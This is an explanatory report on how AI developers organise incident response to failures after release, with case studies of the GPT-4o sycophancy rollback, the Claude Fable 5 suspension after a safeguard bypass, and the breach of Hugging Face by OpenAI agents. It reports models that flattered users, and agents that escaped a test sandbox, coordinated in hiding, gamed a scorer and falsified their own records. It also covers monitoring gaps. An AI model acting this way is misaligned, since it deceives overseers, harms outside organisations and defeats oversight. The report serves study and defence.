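# Rapid response teams for AI failures found after release: organisation, authority and accountability

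## Why a released model needs a standing response team

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, test each model before release and keep finding faults afterwards. A model in public use may give someone dangerous instructions or help with a crime that its safeguards miss. When it works as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software with little supervision, it may also do things nobody asked for. A post-deployment failure is a harmful or unintended behaviour, use or weakness of a model that is discovered after people outside the company have begun using it. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases where the model itself departs from the instructions, goals or limits set by its developer or user.

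A response team has a standing duty to investigate such failures, limit the damage and follow each case until someone has fixed the cause. Computer security has used such teams for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

Early cases were fairly simple. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to dangerous models already on the market, points out that neither system had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawal is harder for a company whose model runs inside its customers' software.

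The number of cases has grown too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. It is unclear how many distinct problems that figure represents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of an AI incident and no settled rule on whether a recurring fault counts once or many times. But even if only a tenth of the reported incidents were distinct problems, a few engineers could not handle them alongside their ordinary work.

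For a response team, an incident is an event, or a newly discovered weakness, that the developer has decided needs a coordinated response. The law uses narrower categories, which trigger duties to report, so a company can have an incident that doesn't count as one in law. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires harm that has already happened: a death or serious injury to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

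### What testing before release misses

Testers can try only a small part of what people will do with a general-purpose model. They also work in a bounded setting, where the model does not interact with other companies' systems, other models or determined criminals. Some harms take months to build up. O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive model could infer that it is under evaluation and behave well until the evaluation ends.

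Other failures arise from improvements made after release, so they cannot be found on the day of release. Researchers and customers connect the model to new tools or build scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The developer also issues small updates that may not go through the full assessment. A base model takes months to build, but these changes can arrive quickly, so the product in use may soon differ from the one the testers examined.

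*Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a small change leads to serious misuse of a released model. After a long safe period, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. The old limit stopped agents a few minutes into every hour, so the higher limit makes agent products practical, and they spread fast. Journalists then discover a political group using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and cannot lift it again for several months. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed this risk, because the model had not changed.

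Adversaries also learn. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company's filters hold for six months, until another developer's powerful model leaks and attackers use it to defeat the filters faster than the company can patch them. Even careful release tests could have missed this, because they measured the filters against the attackers of that time.

Automatic monitoring after release closes part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Such incidents differ from harmful model behaviour, so the share may not carry over. But it is large enough to suggest that a developer needs people whose job is to receive and judge reports, however good its monitors are.

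### How AI failures differ from software faults

The engineers who already deal with software faults can do only part of this work, as Microsoft's security blog post *Incident response for AI* explains. With ordinary software, they replay the input that caused the failure, find the defective code, patch it and replay the input to check the repair. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so replaying it may not reproduce the failure or confirm the repair. Failures also multiply quickly. A gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first one. Microsoft's guidance page *Incident response readiness for AI systems* lists four properties of AI systems that make incidents difficult to handle.

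The established categories of security incident leave out some of the harm a released model can do. Security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether someone breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. If a chatbot gives a user instructions for something dangerous, nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything, so the report ends up under "other", where its urgency is easy to miss. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), helps somewhat because it also counts violations of acceptable use policies as incidents. That definition would probably cover a user who extracts forbidden instructions, but bad medical advice to an honest user would fit less readily.

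The severity of an error depends on its context. A confident false statement is a nuisance in a trivia game but a danger in an answer about medicine. Responders therefore have to ask who received the output and what they were likely to do with it. Counting affected records, as security teams do after a data breach, does not show how serious the error is.

Investigators may narrow down the possible causes of a failure without ever isolating one defect. Suppose an assistant recommends an unsafe dose only when it retrieves an outdated document and the user phrases the question in a certain way. The document, the phrasing, the original training data and later fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) may all contribute. Microsoft advises teams to plan for this ambiguity rather than wait until they are certain.

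Investigators may not have the records they need. Standard security tools log network traffic, logins and file changes, but not a drift in a model's answers after an update. For good privacy reasons, AI services also often keep few logs, delete them early and strip out identities, so investigators may be unable to establish what a particular user saw. If agents are involved, investigators also need to reconstruct which agents the organisation was running, how it configured them, what data they had permission to reach, and whether they used that permission as expected (Microsoft, 2026).

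Microsoft offers this as practitioners' advice and gives no measurements. Of its four points, the ambiguity of causes seems the least specific to AI. Microsoft's comparison is with a single bad line of code, but Nelson and colleagues describe conventional security incidents, too, as broad and complex enough that recovery often takes weeks or months. The points about categories and records have better outside support. Sidhu and colleagues also found no standard classification for AI incidents, and they warn that current agents' memory systems may not preserve enough for an investigation.

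Much of ordinary incident response still applies to AI failures. Microsoft still puts one incident commander in charge of each incident until it is closed or someone else takes over. The commander need not be the person with the most technical expertise. Responders still stop the harm before they fully understand it, and managers still make it safe for staff to raise an alarm that turns out to be false.

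### The response cycle and where it comes from

O'Brien and colleagues arrange the work in four stages.

- Preparation. The developer works out what could go wrong, decides which signs will trigger action, and writes a plan that names who does what and who may decide. It also agrees with customers what they will fall back on if the model becomes unavailable.
- Monitoring and analysis. Staff gather evidence from repeated tests, logs, user reports and the news. They then carry out triage, which means deciding which reports are real, how severe they are and who handles them. The severity level they assign fixes how fast, and by whom, the company handles the incident.
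- Execution. The team begins with containment, action that limits harm before anyone knows or has repaired the cause. Its means are deployment corrections, a term for any restriction a developer places on a released model in response to danger, from blocking one user to withdrawing the model. One option is rollback, replacing the model or a setting with an earlier version. The team also alerts authorities and customers, and privately tells outside organisations that the incident affected them (third-party notification).
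- Recovery and follow-up. The developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and writes a post-incident review: an account of what happened, why, and what will change.

The team uses the lessons to prepare for future failures. They may also be relevant to the company's safety framework, its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions.

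This cycle comes from NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* of 2012. NIST (2025) announced its replacement, Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, on 3 April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and narrow, so a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two, review it and wait for the next. They say incidents are now frequent and more damaging, and recovery is slow. The new revision therefore replaces the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover broad, continuous work on risk that also prepares the organisation for incidents. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, links the two groups, so that staff pass on lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

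| Stage in O'Brien and colleagues | Nearest phase in NIST's 2012 guide | NIST's 2025 functions for that phase |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Monitoring and analysis | Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (improvement) |
| Execution | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) |
| Recovery and follow-up | Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) |

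One difference is that O'Brien and colleagues put the restoration of service in their last stage, while the 2012 guide grouped it with containment. The four stages are still usable. NIST lets organisations choose whichever model suits them, and Microsoft's guidance still directs readers to the 2012 guide for exercises. The loss of detail matters more for an AI developer. Nelson and colleagues left out instructions on how to carry out a response, because these change too often and vary too much between organisations for one fixed document. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It calls for standard playbooks, but for now a developer has to write most of its own.

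### The team and the groups it draws on

Several departments already do part of this work. Reliability engineers keep the service running and know how to reverse a change. Security staff look for intruders, often from a security operations centre, which typically watches the company's systems around the clock. Trust and safety staff deal with abuse, privacy complaints and harmful or illegal content. Alignment researchers study why a model behaves as it does and how to change that behaviour through training. Lawyers advise on what the company must preserve, disclose or keep private.

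The response team's job is to take the report, bring in the right people and stay responsible for the case as it passes between departments. It does not replace any of those departments. O'Brien and colleagues suggest placing this work in a security operations centre, but accept that trust and safety could do much of it. They mainly insist that the process have a clear owner.

NIST's revision no longer treats incident response as a separate activity for separate staff, but Nelson and colleagues still call incident handlers critically important. They say handlers now depend on executives, engineers, lawyers and outside contractors as well. The case for a permanent core is, if anything, stronger for AI failures. When nobody can yet tell whether a harmful answer comes from training, a customer's documents or an attack, each department can plausibly think the problem belongs to another.

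The duty also has to cover nights and weekends. One hypothetical incident in *Deployment corrections* begins at 1 a.m., and the team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. while the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. Companies cover these hours with on-call duty, a schedule under which named people must answer an alert within a set time at any hour.

### Hosted models, published weights and failures in testing

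All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. When a company hosts a model, customers send requests to the company's computers, usually through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and the company can filter, slow or stop the service. When it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models to which an upstream party controls access, and consider the same restrictions largely unenforceable on open models such as Llama 2. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and a warning, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Much the same is true when a model's weights leak.

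Some arrangements fall in between. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. If a partner holds the weights and runs the model, the developer may need that partner's cooperation to impose any restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access and to be especially careful with partners who hold weights.

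A model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, so the line between released and unreleased models is less firm than the term "post-deployment" implies. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that in July 2026 an Anthropic model, told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it went no further. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

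OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal use and public release as three stages of one process, with frontier models monitored in most internal and external settings. The same people often investigate and contain failures at every stage, and several of the best-documented responses of 2026 began with a test.

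## Three responses followed from first sign to repair

Companies have published enough about three recent responses to let readers date most of the steps. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had started to flatter users. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, following a government order. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. That case began in a test, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of it.

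### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It made no announcement because it expected users to notice little. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported users' delusions.

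The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

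Most of OpenAI's tests before release came out well. These included most of the offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on prepared sets of questions, and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and a sycophantic model will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts approval. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do.

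A few of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They complained mainly about tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy by name, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and on 2 May it called that the wrong decision.

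Staff watched usage and user feedback over the first two days, and by Sunday 27 April they had seen that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm while it prepared a rollback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Conditions were very favourable for a rollback, since OpenAI ran the model itself and still had the earlier version. Other rollbacks on this scale may well take longer.

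The three days before the prompt change are harder to explain. VentureBeat attributes the withdrawal to widespread user reports, while OpenAI lists user feedback as one of several signals. OpenAI does not say when the first complaints arrived or who ordered the rollback. The delay could have been in noticing the problem or in deciding to act on it.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison thought the explanation relatively thin. Three days later, OpenAI published the longer account of the tests and the launch decision, which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

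In the longer account, OpenAI also said it would treat faults of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a fault was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The rule on testers' judgement addresses the April mistake most directly, since it would have given the testers who had doubts a way to stop the launch. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or who settles a disagreement, and a promise made within days of a failure is weak evidence of how a company will act under its next deadline.

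### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. Anthropic gives no date for the finding and does not say whether Amazon told it before the government knew.

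At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, a government order restricting foreign access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

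The government decided that foreign nationals must lose access, but Anthropic shut the models down for all other users too because it lacked controls to establish users' nationality. With these controls, it might have kept the models running for Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need such controls.

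The directive did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic inferred the grounds from what officials told it verbally and from a report that it believed had prompted the order. It complied, but objected that a narrow way round the safeguards should not force the recall of a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. It also said governments should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in statute.

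Anthropic gave its technical defence later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that it names for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. The main uncertainty is whether the technique might also work on harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such ability. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But that is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, and the company had good reason to want its product back. The government's side of the argument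 is largely missing.

Users could still use every other Anthropic model. Few of their products could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, though Anthropic said it was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked on a repair with the government and Amazon. It trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier fixes a fault that the company considered minor, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many such requests as a safety margin.

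On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, between 18 and 19 days after the order arrived. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first but only for a restricted group, which suggests that officials cared about who had access as well as how well the safeguards worked.

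It is unclear what persuaded the government. Anthropic reports the new classifier alongside commitments to give government testers earlier access, give prompt notice of significant ways round its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It does not say which of these, if any, the government required. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

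Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main channels around the clock for reports of such bypasses, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale addresses the central disagreement between Anthropic and the government, which was over how serious one finding was. The industry had no agreed way to measure this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. During the test, agents escaped their isolated environment, exchanged information through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also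 took part, but without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

#### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face was harmed. In late May, during other experiments, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared software service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

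On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed that service and put it out of action. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The cybersecurity tests started again on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

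The July responders treated this as a software security fault and, by that standard, acted fast. They did not address the behaviour of the agents, which went back to work in a repaired version of the same setup. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp that the message board existed or what communication between the agents meant. Yet a research team had seen it in May, and on-call responders had described it on 27 June. This information had not reached the people deciding whether the tests could resume.

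It is not known why the on-call staff let the test continue. A test of hacking ability naturally produces suspicious traffic, so they may have considered the alert explained once they knew its source. OpenAI's own judgement differs slightly between two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post summarising the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

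#### Detection by Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access.

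Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that staff may have been slow to see the weekend's alerts, though the company does not say so. Hugging Face also closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know whose system it was.

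AI companies' safeguards hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A safeguard that works as designed can therefore delay people repairing the damage done by another model. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security users.

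#### OpenAI identifies its own agents

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it did so as a customer worried about its own data and did not yet suspect its own agents.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual use of credentials inside the research environment. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this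 exchange his favourite detail of the story.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, and Hugging Face's own security team had contained it. OpenAI's measures from 19 July onwards protected its own systems and anyone the agents might have reached next, but did not limit the damage at Hugging Face.

In the first hours of 20 July responders disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The same day OpenAI blocked the test completely and, at first, cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. By 23 July staff had reported that every task involving that family of research models was shut down, and had locked the weights away. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version still running, with little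 traffic. Shutting down a model in a research environment evidently depends on a complete list of its copies, which OpenAI did not have in the first week.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The news site The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that this came five days after Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party, and that nobody knew whether the complaint to law enforcement would stand. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the disclosure did not mention the signs in May and June. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

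#### The training pauses

OpenAI also slowed its work on new models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment while it strengthened the research environment and tested it against attack. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while OpenAI ran smaller experiments first to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Some research had slowly resumed under new controls.

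The pause went further than containment. OpenAI had already shut down the model that did most of the damage, and it was now holding back others because they might behave the same way. The company says the pause cost it a good deal and delayed its research. Its August post gives no dates for the pause and names no test that a model must pass before the largest run can begin, so an outsider could not have told from it how close OpenAI was to restarting.

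#### The August reports

Three accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post, while METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published a joint study. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside study at 91.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

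METR and Redwood also corrected the diagnosis. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the test's solutions, but hiding those better would not have removed the cause. OpenAI's analysis partly supports this conclusion. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed. The company is now training models to report a broken task, or stop, instead of looking for a way around it.

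The evidence has weak points. Agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of those they checked. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though METR says that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions.

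Neither METR nor Redwood assessed how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, so the public has only OpenAI's version of the decision of 27 June. The company admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan, with rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or let it restart.

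Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff chose not to pause the test. They could not have shown that the alert was false, because the agents were doing what it suggested. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test, but only if someone had ranked the alert as severe enough.

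OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it now runs, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI got better at detecting this kind of behaviour during the investigation, and a system adjusted after an event tends to do well on the same event. Such monitors already existed in July, but OpenAI was not running them on this test.

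### Comparing the intervals

| Interval | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known sign inside the developer to recognition | Testers had doubts before release on 24 April; recognition on 27 April | Unknown | About 8 weeks (late May to 20 July) |
| Start of the failure to recognition | 3 days | Unknown; the order came 3 days after release | 11 days for OpenAI (9 to 20 July); under 5 days for Hugging Face |
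| Recognition or alert to first containment | Same day | Same day as the order | 5½ hours after the alert of 19 July |
| First containment to full containment | About 2 days | Same day | 10 days (19 to 29 July) |
| Recognition to public disclosure | 2 days | Same day as the order | 1 day |
| First disclosure to detailed account | 3 days | 18 days | 36 days |
| Withdrawal to return | None: users got the earlier version | 18 to 19 days | None: the main model was never on sale |

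In both of its cases, OpenAI acted within hours once the right people understood the problem, but it lost more time before that. Testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before anyone outside the company had used it, and staff had seen the message board about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. These delays are a fair argument for assigning someone to hear tentative concerns and giving that person the authority to stop a release or a test.

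Hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is, though. OpenAI does not say how many other testers' doubts or security alerts proved unfounded in the same months. If there were hundreds, a rule to stop work for each would be disruptive, and staff would soon look for ways around it. The two warnings that turned out to matter are not enough to set a sensible threshold for stopping work.

Fable 5 is a poor test of how fast a company responds, because the government set the timetable and Anthropic disputed the need. The case does show that a developer can switch off a widely used hosted model on the day it decides to. Restoring the model took far longer because Anthropic needed someone else's agreement.

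Three cases are too few to establish a typical response time, and these three are not a representative sample. Two come from one company, and in all three the developer kept control of the model. The public was also likely to hear of each case whatever the developer said, because ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, Fable 5's customers lost their service, and Hugging Face published first. The public does not hear about failures that a team catches early and repairs quietly, or about those that nobody has noticed. Response teams may therefore perform considerably better or worse than these cases suggest.

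## How problems are detected, reported and ranked

A response team cannot start work until a report reaches it, and in both of OpenAI's cases the company lost most of its time before that point. Reports can come from the company's own software, from staff and users, or from people with no connection to the company. Each channel misses problems that another might find.

### Automated classifiers

Classifiers scan far more material than people could. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company searches ChatGPT for signs of violence. The company uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When the software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer examines the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag,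 find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Staff then assess the risk against structured criteria.

Classifiers work quickly, at any hour, for kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. They work less well when the danger depends on intent, since a novelist and a would-be attacker may ask the same question, or when a series of messages is alarming but no single message is. A classifier built to find dangerous content also won't detect that a model has started flattering people.

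### Later review of conversations and agents' actions

Software can also review what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers at its business customers, describes a system that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions when they do something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system examines the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop the conversation. But the agent keeps working during the review, so it may finish a harmful action before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action.

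Coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI monitors requests through its Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer's software preserves the context in certain ways. The system does not cover the Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply there. Customers can subscribe to alerts, which give at most a category of concern and may give no reason, for instance when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain none of its data. In that case the customer may hold the only records that could explain what happened, and OpenAI's responders would have to ask for them.

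The monitoring system looks for one known type of problem, but OpenAI has also tried to find failures that nobody thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to judge past ChatGPT conversations. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, work out whether ChatGPT caused it, and group similar failures. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

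One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data but did not make clear whether whole rows should go. ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing everything. The mistaken assumption came to light only when the user complained, so a test of the code alone could easily have missed it.

The method can miss problems that users like. Many people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, so their mood would often not have prompted the judges to look for a problem. OpenAI also searches only the conversations of users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. More capable judges did better in Sheahan's tests, but those tests contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so false alarms would make up more of the results in real use.

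A known incident gives investigators something more definite to search for. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI's review found further cases of agents escaping their intended limits, according to a Reuters report relayed by CTech. Such searches depend on the company having kept its records, and they can be slow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable that his company was working through petabytes of agents' logs.

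### User complaints and Anthropic's three faults

A product's many users see it under conditions that no test reproduces. But they also complain about correct answers, and they rarely know whether they have met a new fault or an old limitation. Microsoft advises companies to watch for sudden rises in the number of reports, which may be more informative than any single report.

Anthropic received complaints about its Claude models in August 2025 and took weeks to explain them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models. None of them involved dangerous behaviour, but the account is unusually clear about why a company can have many reports of a problem and still not find the cause.

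The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

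The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August, before anyone had diagnosed the first. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from an attempt to improve how Claude selects each word. The change triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. A workaround had been masking the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

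Complaints had started in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often still reaches an acceptable answer after an isolated mistake. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and Anthropic had no good way to match complaints to its recent changes. Even when negative reports jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

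Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers had trouble examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. A complaint sent through the app with the conversation attached was probably much more useful to them than the same complaint on social media.

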